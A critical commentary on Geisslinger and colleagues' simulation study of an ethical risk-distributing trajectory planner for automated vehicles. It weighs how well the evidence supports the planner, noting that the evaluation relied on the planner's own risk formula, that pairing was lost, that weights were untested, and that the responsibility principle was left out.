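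The ethical and selfish planners both considered risk, and both reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's risk was similar under the two, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as moving risk from vulnerable road users to the car, with the risk to vulnerable road users falling by more than the car's rose. Vulnerable road users still faced a higher risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

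This is good evidence that the principles do what their designers intended, but weaker evidence that they would make the roads safer. The risks were estimated with the planner's own formula, so the ethical planner was judged on the quantity it had tried to minimise. The simulated crashes were a more independent check, and in them the harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The rarity of harms is a problem here too, even though the scenarios were partly designed to produce them.

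The comparison also lost some of the advantage of pairing, because the 100 highest risks under one planner may come from different scenarios than the 100 highest under another. Counting how many scenarios were safer for the cyclist with the ethical planner, and how many were less safe, would have shown whether the improvement was widespread or came from a few cases.

All the principles in the test had equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues offer only as an example, and they did not report a sensitivity analysis that varied them. Principles with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the result. The maximin term ignores probability, so a possible harm of 0.5 counts as 0.5 even if a collision is very unlikely, while the average risk might be 0.03. The planner can shrink the maximin term by raising it to a power, but then the choice of power matters as much as the choice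 of weight.

Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other traffic followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did. Elsewhere in the paper, they worry that pedestrians may learn to step in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop, and hope that the responsibility principle would discourage this. The simulation included no pedestrians who could behave this way, so it could not show whether they would or whether the principle would deter them.
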